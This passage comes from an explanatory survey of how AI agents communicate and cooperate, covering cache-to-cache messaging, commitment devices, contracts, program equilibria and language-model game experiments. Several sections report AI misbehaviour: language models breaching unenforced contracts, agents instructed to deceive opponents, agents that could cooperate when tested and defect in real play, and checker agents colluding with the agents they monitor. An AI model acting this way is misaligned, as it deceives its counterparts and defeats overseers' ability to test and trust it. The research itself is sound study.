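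*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026), a smaller audit, suggests that a sender's working can sometimes help the receiver. On harder maths problems, receiving a cache of the sender's working raised Qwen3-4B's score by 15 points. A cache from a different problem still raised it by 8.3 points, so only the other 6.7 depended on having the right cache. Qwen3-8B kept most of its gain when given a cache from a different problem.

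Cheng and colleagues also ran their made-up facts through a released version of Cache-to-Cache that connects two larger Qwen models. The receiver got about 23% right whether it was given the correct cache or a wrong one. This is a harsh test, since Fu and colleagues designed the method for two models that have read the same text. Still, the result is consistent with how well their receiver did when paired with a copy of itself.

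### Passing caches between different models

Newer methods can transfer facts between models that have read different texts. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter first to convert the sender's cache into the one the receiver would have built from the same text, and then to help the receiver answer questions. In one test, Qwen3-8B read maths problems and passed its converted cache to Qwen3-4B, which was not given the problems. Qwen3-4B solved 81.6% of them, compared with 63.2% when it was given both the problems and a message from Qwen3-8B. The pair also used about five times as much computing power when they communicated by message.

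Again, only the adapter was trained for this kind of task. Chen and colleagues also tested three tasks outside the training. When both models could see the question, text beat the cache on two of the three for nearly every pair of Qwen3 models. Transfer from Mistral-7B to Qwen3-4B, which come from different developers, showed a similar pattern. When only the Mistral model saw the question, the cache beat text on the three tasks in the training and lost on the other three.

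In *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two models different halves of the evidence for a question. Across all nine sender-receiver combinations of a Qwen, a Gemma and a Llama model, their trained translator averaged 52.4 points, against 48.9 for text, and was 6.8 times as fast. Text scored higher on one of the five question sets. Direct exchange between different models therefore works, at least for small models and familiar kinds of task.

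Exchanging caches is hard to extend to a large and varied group. Chen and colleagues' method needs a new adapter for each pair of models in each direction, so ten models that all exchange caches would need 90. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids training by passing on only the sender's final-layer vectors, after a rotation that can be calculated directly. It had the best or joint best score on 22 of 26 combinations of model and task. But all these methods need access to both models' internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders and which Agent2Agent is designed not to require.

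Caches are also large. According to *Think Before You Speak* (2026), Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, each of which stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers per token. That comes to 73,728 numbers per token, or about 147 kilobytes at 16 bits each. A 1,000-token document takes up a few kilobytes, but its cache takes up about 147 megabytes. Sending that cache at 100 megabits per second would take about 12 seconds, longer than many models need to read the document.

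*Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that leaving out parts of what a sender transmits largely preserved performance. How much the sender can leave out depends on what the receiver already has. Chen and colleagues divided a Qwen3-4B cache into 288 groups of keys and values. A receiver that could see the maths problem scored 88.3% with the 10 most useful groups and 91.7% with all 288. When the receiver couldn't see the problem, its accuracy was still low with 150 groups.

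### Languages that agents invent

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can also develop their own codes. In a typical experiment, a sender sees a target picture and sends a symbol to a receiver, which has to pick out the target from several pictures. Both agents get a reward if the receiver picks correctly. The symbols mean nothing at first. But if the sender happens to use symbol 7 slightly more often for dogs, the receiver gets more reward by choosing dogs when it sees a 7, which rewards the sender for using 7 that way.

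Observers can easily see meaning in such a code when there is none. Zhang and Emu draw on earlier research that separated positive signalling, where the message depends on what the sender knows, from positive listening, where the receiver's behaviour depends on the message. That research showed that common measures can detect signalling even when the receiver ignores the message. In Hayler and colleagues' cat-and-dog game, suppose Alice always turns on the light for a cat and Bob always guesses dog. Someone who recorded only Alice's behaviour would find a perfect code, although it has no effect on Bob. Researchers can test whether a message matters by changing it and checking whether the receiver acts differently and whether the team scores worse, as Cheng and colleagues did with caches.

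Even a code that passes this test may be useless outside the team. Agents from another training run might use symbol 7 for cats, much as separately trained agents pulled different levers in Hu and colleagues' game. A code also lasts only if the sender and receiver share some interests. If the sender gains by misleading the receiver, the receiver does better to ignore the messages, and the symbols lose their meaning.

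### Should messages stay in words?

The main argument for having agents communicate in text is that people can read it. If a team of agents deletes the wrong files, a text log may show which agent misunderstood which instruction. Liu's survey lists debugging, safety review, human oversight and cooperation between organisations as reasons to keep text. A text log also stays readable after the models that wrote it are replaced, while a cache is of little use to a new model without an adapter.

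Having to write may also make messages better. A sender with room for 200 words has to decide what matters, and the receiver doesn't have to search through everything the sender has read. This is plausible but mostly conjecture. Liu, Zhang and colleagues point out that a sender usually writes without knowing what is already in the receiver's context, so it may cut a fact the receiver needs. The receiver can ask a follow-up question, but this takes another round of writing and reading.

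The main argument for agents exchanging caches instead of words is that it is faster and takes less computation, and this is where the evidence for caches is strongest. Words can also be ambiguous. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a coding agent tells a writing agent where to insert some text by referring to a tag that marks paragraph breaks. The writing agent doesn't understand the tag's role and puts the text in the wrong place.

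Readable messages also help oversight only if somebody reads them. In Zou and colleagues' tests, one team of agents that communicated in text produced about 54,000 tokens per problem on a maths competition, which would take a person roughly three hours to read. Another model would probably do the checking. Zou and colleagues offer a debugging mode that converts their agents' internal states into text, but that text could leave out whatever the next agent relied on.

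Liu's survey favours a mixture. Agents would use words wherever people need to check the work or the agents belong to different organisations, and closely linked agents would share internal states when speed matters. The most tightly coordinated teams would then be the hardest for people to follow.

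## Can agents bind themselves to a promise?

Good communication between two agents isn't enough to make their promises believable. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for its partner), a player who has promised to cooperate still gets more by defecting, so neither has reason to trust the other's promise.

A commitment device makes a promise binding, either by removing the option to break it or by penalizing whoever does. But a binding promise to cooperate unconditionally would be a mistake here, because the partner could then defect and get a payoff of 5. A useful promise has to depend on what the partner promises.

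### Promises that depend on other promises

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates if the other spouse also hired a flexible lawyer, and is aggressive otherwise. With the payoffs above, two flexible lawyers earn their clients 3 each. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer, or hires none, faces an aggressive opponent and gets at most 1. Hiring flexible lawyers is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the spouses play only once.

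In this example, each lawyer responds to which lawyer the other side chose, not to what that lawyer does. Promises that depend on the other side's actions can be circular and impossible to keep together. For example, if two shops each advertise a price $50 below the other's, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements.

The theorem covers any two-player game with a finite number of actions. For every such game there is a set of commitment devices that makes a wide range of deals stable. A deal γ is a probability distribution over the game's outcomes, and uᵢ(γ) is player i's average payoff from it. The players can reach γ as a Nash equilibrium if, for each player i and opponent j,

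uᵢ(γ) ≥ min over σⱼ of max over σᵢ of uᵢ(σᵢ, σⱼ)

where σᵢ and σⱼ are the players' strategies, which may be random. The right-hand side is the most that player i can get when j tries to keep i's payoff as low as possible. In this prisoner's dilemma it is 1, so mutual cooperation qualifies. So do very lopsided deals. If A defects on a cooperating B two-thirds of the time and both cooperate the rest of the time, A averages 4.33 and B averages 1.

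In the proof, each player submits a proposed deal, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the deals match, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to pick an outcome. Neither player can rig the draw, because the result is random as long as one of the numbers is. If the deals differ, each player uses their fallback action, which holds down the other's payoff.

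The theorem requires each device to recognise the device the other player chose, every pair of devices to produce definite actions, and nobody to override a device afterwards. Players may also decline to commit, in which case the other side's device can't detect in advance what they will do. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the result to players with private information, provided they can also make disclosure of that information conditional. Programs that read each other's code are one way to build such devices.

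Kalai and colleagues showed what is mathematically possible but left open which devices would work in practice. The players must also settle on the same deal out of infinitely many, and the theorem gives no reason to choose a fair deal over a lopsided one.

### Contracts and mediators

A contract can leave players free to defect but make it unprofitable. Suppose that a defector has to pay 2.5 to a partner who cooperated. The payoffs become:

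| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| A defects | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 3 by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 2.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is better either way, and both players have reason to sign, since they would otherwise get 1 each. Any payment above 2 would work.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, added contracts like this to multi-agent reinforcement learning. One agent proposes transfers of reward that depend on what the agents do, and the contract takes effect only if all the others accept. Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if everyone can see the full state and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every equilibrium without empty threats gives the group the highest possible total reward. They then trained groups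 of two, four and eight agents in five environments:

| Environment | Conflict | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting pays more | Defectors pay the others |
| Public goods | Investments grow by 20%, but all agents share the proceeds equally | Agents pay for what they don't invest |
| Harvest | Apples grow back more slowly where few are left | Agents pay for picking where apples are sparse |
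| Cleanup | Apples need a clean river, but cleaning earns nothing | The others pay for each piece of waste removed |
| Emergency merge | Slow cars hold up an ambulance | The ambulance pays cars that let it pass |

In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts produced the highest possible total reward at all three group sizes, while agents that trained separately ended up defecting. Letting agents give each other rewards without a contract didn't solve the problem. In Harvest and Cleanup, standard training sometimes settled on poor contracts, so Christoffersen and colleagues had agents practise under random contracts before learning which ones to propose and accept. In the last three environments, this method did at least as well as a single controller trained to run all the agents, except in two-agent Harvest, where the agents had enough room to stay out of each other's way.

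These contracts were easy to agree on because the researchers had designed one for each environment, and the agents chose only the size of the payment. In the proof, the proposer keeps the entire gain, and the guarantee fails if two or more agents can make proposals. No agent could break a contract, since the environment transferred the rewards itself.

Players can cooperate without payments through a mediator, a third party that publishes a plan and then acts for any player who delegates to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other then gets 3 by also delegating and at most 1 by acting for itself. Both players have to trust the mediator to follow its plan.

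### Devices that suit software

A self-executing contract is a program that holds the parties' money and pays it out when agreed conditions are met. People can use these too, but few can read the code, and drafting one for a small deal is rarely worth the effort. An agent could write and check one in seconds. But the program can pay out only what the parties have deposited, and it can respond only to the data it receives. It might be able to confirm that a report has arrived, but not that the report is any good. It will also follow its terms even in situations nobody foresaw.

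Attested hardware can prove which program a machine is running. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Another agent can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of a program it has already inspected. People have no comparable way to prove what they intend. However, a language model's fingerprint identifies the model without showing how it will behave. The proof also relies on the manufacturer and on the key staying secret, and researchers have extracted such keys from commercial chips. The owner can still turn the machine off or run a different agent elsewhere.

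An agent that can change its own code could remove its ability to break a promise. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) argues that this would make drastic, lifelong commitments much easier for advanced AI than for people. The change is convincing only if others can verify it and know that nobody will restore an earlier copy. It is also hard to be sure that an edit to a neural network had the intended effect. If the promise was a mistake, the agent can't take it back.

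Promises are easier to enforce when others can check afterwards whether the parties kept them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, contrast such promises with commitments about how a delegate will make its decisions, which require others to see its reasoning. For example, a court could more easily establish whether an agent delivered the goods than whether it bargained with the aims its owner claims to have given it.

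### What language models do with contracts

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with instructions to maximise their own points. On a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 7% when they played once with no mechanism to support cooperation. Showing agents the record of a new partner's past behaviour raised the average to only 23–32%, while playing repeatedly with the same partner raised it to 59%, mediators to 70% and contracts to 80%. The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

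Weaker models caused part of the shortfall. For instance, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often failed to delegate to the mediator. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which better-scoring models gradually replaced the others. This competition favoured cooperation when agents had repetition, mediators or contracts, and payoffs rose to 99% or more. With no device, payoffs fell to 2%.

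How agents write a contract can also matter. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a board of coloured squares, where each agent lacked chips the other held. Agents could promise to spend chips on each other's moves, and without a contract they broke 32% of these promises on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

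On boards where each agent needed the other's chips, pairs without a contract both finished 61% of the time. The rate was 79% when software turned their agreement into code, and 46% when the agreement stayed in ordinary language and another model decided at each move whether it applied. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 of the four payments a pair needed, so the agents still had to trade for the rest. Agents with ordinary-language contracts traded less, often because they treated the contract as enough.

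In both experiments, software carried out the contracts. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) tested newer models on contracts that nothing enforced. In the main setting, a caterer and a customer took turns delivering food and paying for it over 11 weeks. Each model's partner was a program that kept to the contract until the model broke it. The models broke the contract in 16 to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol broke it most often when playing the customer, typically by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. It earned only about 6% more than a customer that kept to the contract.

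Making the contracts easier to fulfil didn't reduce the breaches. However, the prompts told the models to maximise their own payoff. Adding an instruction not to cheat, or a warning that they would deal with the same partner again, cut the breach rate to between 2.8 and 13.1%. But a partner can't normally see an agent's instructions, and an owner may earn more by leaving out the instruction not to cheat.

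Enforcement wouldn't solve every problem that Sajja and Zimmermann found. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the deals left at least one side worse off than no deal would have. Making those deals binding would have locked the losing side into them.

### Racing to commit first

Agents can also use commitments to bully each other. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can keep going or swerve. Suppose that if only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, they get 3 each, and if neither does, they crash and lose 9 each. If driver A visibly throws away the steering wheel, driver B does best to swerve, so A gets 5. B has the same reason to commit first, and if both commit before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

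In what Kokotajlo calls a commitment race, an agent wins by getting others to learn of its commitment before they have made their own, so it has a reason to commit before thinking things through. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each decide early on to punish anyone who makes unfair demands, but they use slightly different formulas for what is fair. When they meet years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and their commitments require both to fight.

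One objection is that capable agents would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that they would all gain from waiting and learning more, but each gains by committing early. Another objection is that costly threats are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that AI systems could make more extreme commitments and might care less about their reputations. He describes the essay's claims as weakly held, and the argument assumes that agents give in to any credible threat. Others would have little reason to threaten an agent known to refuse, but refusing is also a commitment, which the agent has to make before the threat arrives.

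A possible remedy is to make all commitments provisional for a fixed period, after which each party considers the others' commitments and confirms or withdraws its own. This could prevent accidental crashes, but the parties might then race to confirm first. They could also agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each driver an average payoff of 3. However, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that if each driver expects the other to swerve, each expects a payoff of 5 and will refuse the coin toss.

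Their alternative is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the game that leaves no player worse off however they would have played the original. In one example, B has an extra option, to concede, which gives A 8 and B 0. B would never choose it, since swerving always pays B more, but it produces the largest total. The players sign a binding agreement that sets their real actions and payments according to what each of them writes on a piece of paper:

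| What they write | Original payoffs (A, B) | Payoffs under the agreement (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If A writes "dare" and B writes "swerve", for example, B concedes in the real game and A pays B 3 of its 8 points. If both write "dare", a lottery decides whether they crash or both swerve. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic choice as before and should choose the same way, and they can sign without agreeing on who would have won.

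A crash leaves the pair with 24 fewer points in total than any other outcome. Drivers without the option to concede could agree that if both write "dare", they will avoid the crash but still lose 9 points each, and the 24 points saved will go to an outsider who bought the right to them in advance. Their incentives stay the same, and they split the sale price whatever happens. If each dares one time in six, the right is worth 24 × 1/36, or two-thirds of a point. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a related approach, in which programs that would otherwise clash switch to a better outcome.

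All these schemes need a way to enforce the agreement, and the written game helps only if players treat it like the original. There may also be several safe improvements, which creates a new bargaining problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) found that allowing payments tends to make this problem harder, because the players can then argue over how to divide the gains. The agreement also doesn't stop two stubborn drivers from both daring, although in this example each would lose 2 points instead of 9.

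## What changes when agents can read each other's programs?

Agents that can read each other's programs can make believable promises without the outside enforcement a contract needs, provided the programs run as written. In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the other player's source code as input and outputs a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea back to work by R. Preston McAfee and J.V. Howard in the 1980s.

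### Cooperating only with exact copies

McAfee and Howard both described a program that Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot. It compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for its partner), two CliqueBots get 3 each. They are a program equilibrium because a player who submits any other text faces defection and gets at most 1. The divorcing couple's flexible lawyers were stable for the same reason.

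The comparison also fails when programs differ in harmless ways. If one programmer renames a variable or adds a space, two CliqueBots that work the same way will defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues compare a world of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A CliqueBot could carry a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to write the list in advance.

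### Proving that the other program will cooperate

FairBot, the alternative that Barasz and colleagues studied, bases its choice on what the opponent will do instead of how the opponent's code is written. It searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can describe programs because any text can be encoded as a number. If these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

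Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, but this result is less obvious. The first needs a proof that the second will cooperate, which depends on whether the second finds a proof that the first will cooperate, and so on. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what the two programs would do. After five minutes of discussion, around 95% guessed that the proof search would fail and both programs would defect.

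The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Write □P for "P has a proof" and ⊢ P for "arithmetic proves P". The theorem is then:

if ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, if arithmetic can prove the claim "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P. This is surprising because the claim sounds safe for any P, yet arithmetic can prove it only for statements it can prove anyway. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that if P is a contradiction, the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

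For two FairBots, let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". Barasz and colleagues' proof has five steps:

1. □A → B, and □B → A. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other will.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of step 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). Anyone with a proof of both statements has a proof of each.
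4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from steps 3 and 2.
5. A and B. This is Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as P.

Arithmetic can prove every step, so each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates.

Löb's theorem avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if S has a proof, then P". Suppose S has a proof. Arithmetic can check that proof, so it can prove both S and □S, the statement that S has a proof. P follows from these two. A proof of S would therefore give a proof of P, and we assumed that if P has a proof, then P is true. So if S has a proof, then P. This is S itself, so we have proved S. Since S now has a proof, P follows.

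The same argument doesn't work for mutual defection, because FairBot never looks for proofs of defection and defects only when its search for a proof of cooperation fails. Two FairBots are also an equilibrium, since a player who switches to a program that defects will face defection. Unlike CliqueBots, FairBots can cooperate when their programmers used different languages, or even somewhat different axioms.

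Real programs can't search for proofs forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proved that two FairBots still cooperate if they give up after checking all proofs of up to k characters, as long as k is large enough. Trying every possible text in order would take far too long, but Critch and colleagues point out that the programs could try a known proof of cooperation first and finish in a fraction of a second.

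### Friendlier programs can do worse

Critch and colleagues also studied CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). Unlike FairBot, CUPOD cooperates by default, and it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. Yet two CUPODs that can search long enough defect against each other. By the same argument from Löb's theorem, they find a proof that they will defect, and so they do. If they could check only very short proofs, they would find no such proof and would cooperate. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions with CUPOD-like policies should change them before opening themselves to inspection.

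In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD, for a proof system that treats cooperation and defection symmetrically. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns FairBot into CUPOD, and turns any proof about their moves into an equally long proof about the swapped programs. The two must therefore make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues checked the result with the proof assistant Lean.

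FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 where it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and with itself but exploits unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues argue that people do this all the time, since nobody feels they owe a cold virus anything for not mutating into something worse.

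No program can be the best against every opponent. Whatever program a player chooses, somebody could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program.

### Running the other program

A program could run its opponent's code to see what it does, instead of proving things about it. But if both programs do this, each run starts another and neither ever makes a move. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability, ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

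Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. The first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, but each run has a 5% chance of cooperating outright and ending the chain. The chain lasts 20 runs on average and goes past 100 less than 1% of the time. The last program cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the one it ran, so both players always cooperate.

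A player who switches to a program that always defects meets cooperation only 5% of the time and averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 instead of 3. Defecting only occasionally doesn't help either, because the program defects just as often in the opponent's simulation. The program also can't be written to cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real game, because it receives the same input in both.

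This approach doesn't require understanding the opponent's code. It is also compatible with the proof-based approach. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) showed that Oesterheld's program and FairBot cooperate with each other.

With three players, each program has to run two others. At ε = 0.05, each run starts 1.9 more on average, so the tenth round of simulations would contain about 600 runs, and the process might never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by having each program pass random numbers to the programs it runs. The numbers determine how many more levels of simulation are allowed, and every program passes on a lower limit than it received. The process therefore ends, and the programs can save time by storing results instead of repeating identical runs.

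### Too many stable outcomes

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games, similar to the one Kalai and colleagues later proved for commitment devices. The main difference is that in his theorem the players' moves must be independent, so the programs can't use a joint random draw to pick an outcome. Like CliqueBot, the proof relies on exact comparison of program texts. Everyone submits the same text, which lists each player's part in the deal and a punishment for anyone whose text differs.

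Lopsided deals can therefore also be stable. Suppose A's program defects half the time if B's program always cooperates with it, and defects all the time otherwise. Because B can read A's program, B can believe this threat as much as it could believe a promise to cooperate. B averages 1.5 if its program always cooperates and gets at most 1 otherwise, so B does best to cooperate, and A averages 4. But B could submit a program that makes the same demand of A, and if both do so, they get 1 each.

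Cooper and colleagues found that simulation can achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem if the players' programs all see the same random numbers, but not if each has its own. In one of their examples, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. If one cheats while the other two cooperate, the cheat gets 14 and the others get nothing. The other two can prevent this by each hiring a lawyer, which leaves all three pirates with 9, but one lawyer isn't enough.

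When the pirates' programs share random numbers, the two honest programs detect cheating at the same time. Without shared random numbers, one program's simulation may show cheating while the other's doesn't, so only one pirate hires a lawyer. The first pirate can then average at least 10.66 by cheating three-quarters of the time, so cooperation isn't stable.

The players still have to settle on one of the stable outcomes. Some evidence suggests that competition would favour cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues worked out how eight programs do against one another in a prisoner's dilemma. The programs included FairBot, CUPOD, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. The researchers found three groups of equilibria: one in which everyone cooperates, one in which everyone defects, and one in which both players cooperate 61% of the time. They then simulated populations in which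 programs with higher payoffs became more common. Every population ended up fully cooperating. At least 95% still did when the researchers changed the set of programs or made a different assumption about an unsolved problem in logic.

But Duclaux and colleagues chose the eight programs, and none makes a lopsided demand like A's. Barasz and colleagues also note that in games with several good outcomes, programs like FairBot turn the problem into a bargaining problem but don't provide a way to solve it.

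### How far does this reach neural networks?

Most of the programs in these results are a few lines long. Anyone with access to a neural network can also read its weights, but those are billions of numbers that don't reveal what the network will do. Cooper and colleagues think proving anything about a large network's output may be impossible. If so, FairBot would defect even against a network that was going to cooperate. Critch and colleagues see a possible benefit in such defection, because it would reward developers for making programs whose cooperation is easy to verify.

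Simulation looks more practical, since a neural network is easy to run. But the agent's owner would have to share its weights, prompt, tools and memory, since they all affect its decisions. The agent also must not be able to tell a simulation from the real game.

Duclaux and colleagues proved a general version of this last requirement. If each player can always change their program's move without changing anything the opponent sees, program equilibria allow only the outcomes that were already stable when players chose moves directly. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing an agent on sample cases therefore doesn't help if the agent can recognise the tests, because it could cooperate in every test and defect in the real game.

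Partial information can be enough, though. In further simulations, Duclaux and colleagues gave each of their eight programs only a signal with the probabilities of facing each possible opponent. A program cooperated if it was likely enough to be facing an opponent it was willing to cooperate with. When the required probability was 80%, no program cooperated if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but every simulated population reached full cooperation if it removed 48%. When the required probability was 50%, removing 14% was enough, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

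The exact figures depend on the eight programs, and Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between those programs and language models. They were also interested in preventing cooperation. Developers who use one agent to check another's work don't want the two to collude, so it may be safer to limit what the agents can learn about each other.

### Language models that write and read strategies

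A language model can avoid exposing its weights by writing a short program to play for it. People have found it hard to write programs that make good use of an opponent's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the three highest-scoring programs in a 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand such programs. They showed the models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string. Models made more mistakes on programs that used randomness. The strategies came from a public library that may have been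 in the models' training data, and their programmers weren't trying to mislead a reader, as an opponent might.

In the main experiment, two instances of Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each other. They repeated this ten times, and could read the opponent's previous program before writing the next. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often than the others did, but didn't score much more than the agents they played.

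Each program received the opponent's current code when it ran, but after the first game the agents mostly stopped writing programs that used it. Instead, they studied the opponent's old program when writing a new one. Their programs became simpler and were often variants of tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move). Tit-for-tat works because the game has several rounds, so the experiment is weak evidence that reading code produces cooperation in a single round.

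Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which higher-scoring types of agent became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations could settle on either the honest or the deceptive type. In a second game, where players moved around a grid and could take coins at each other's expense, the agents that simply maximised their payoff always took over.

Glass replaced the programs with strategies in plain English. In each round, one player either splits a sum equally with the other or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided which choice the first player's strategy implied. Glass entered nine strategies. The winner, Mirror, shares with any player that would share with it. Always sharing came eighth. Never sharing came last because none of the seven conditional strategies shared with it.

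A language model can recognise a strategy even when it is reworded, which avoids CliqueBot's main problem, but the model can misread what the strategy means. No equivalent of Löb's theorem guarantees a good result, either. When Mirror plays itself, sharing and not sharing are both consistent with its rule, and Claude happened to choose sharing. The set-up also favoured cooperation, because Glass scored money on a scale where each extra dollar counted for less, so being shared with once made up for sharing with five others, and because only one of the nine strategies was selfish.

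### Cooperating with similar agents

Agents may be able to cooperate when they know only how similar they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studied games in which each agent sees a single number that measures how much the two differ. An agent could cooperate if the difference is small and defect otherwise. If its partner becomes more inclined to defect, the difference grows and the agent stops cooperating. In theory, this allows the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the code, and simple machine-learning methods could learn to cooperate this way. But the number has to be accurate and change when an agent becomes less cooperative.

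In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar they were to their partner in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often because it treated its partner as a separate player whose choice it couldn't affect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at the highest levels.

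Kundu and colleagues describe much of this behaviour with a simple model. Suppose two agents are cooperating and one considers switching to defection. It assumes that the other will switch too with probability b, the similarity between them. With the payoffs used here, switching would earn it an average of

b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5 = 5 − 4b.

Once b is at least one half, this is no better than the 3 the agent gets by cooperating. The calculation makes sense only if general similarity predicts similarity in this decision, and an agent that looks similar in tests may still defect.

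Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a score for their similarity to a partner, based on answers to standard tests such as moral dilemmas or science questions. The choice of test barely affected how much the models cooperated. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores based on random noise, and three of the nine models cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. An agent that cooperates on such weak grounds is easy to exploit, because a partner can defect without changing anything the agent sees.

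## Does it help that the agents are copies of one model?

Copies of one model are the extreme case of similar agents, and they often interact because many users choose from the same few leading models. Copies may make decisions the same way, have the same knowledge and pursue the same goals, but they can share one of these traits without the others.

Instances of one model tend to make similar decisions when they read the same text. They share what the model learned in training, but an instance that has spent an hour reading a company's files has information that a new one lacks. Their goals come largely from their instructions. If a buyer and a seller each use an instance of the same model to agree on the price of a car, one tries to lower the price and the other to raise it. Kundu and colleagues note that exact copies are rare in practice because both agents would need the same base model,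 numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt.

If copies share a goal, as they might in a firm staffed by one model, they don't face a prisoner's dilemma. Their shared way of making decisions matters more when their goals conflict.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

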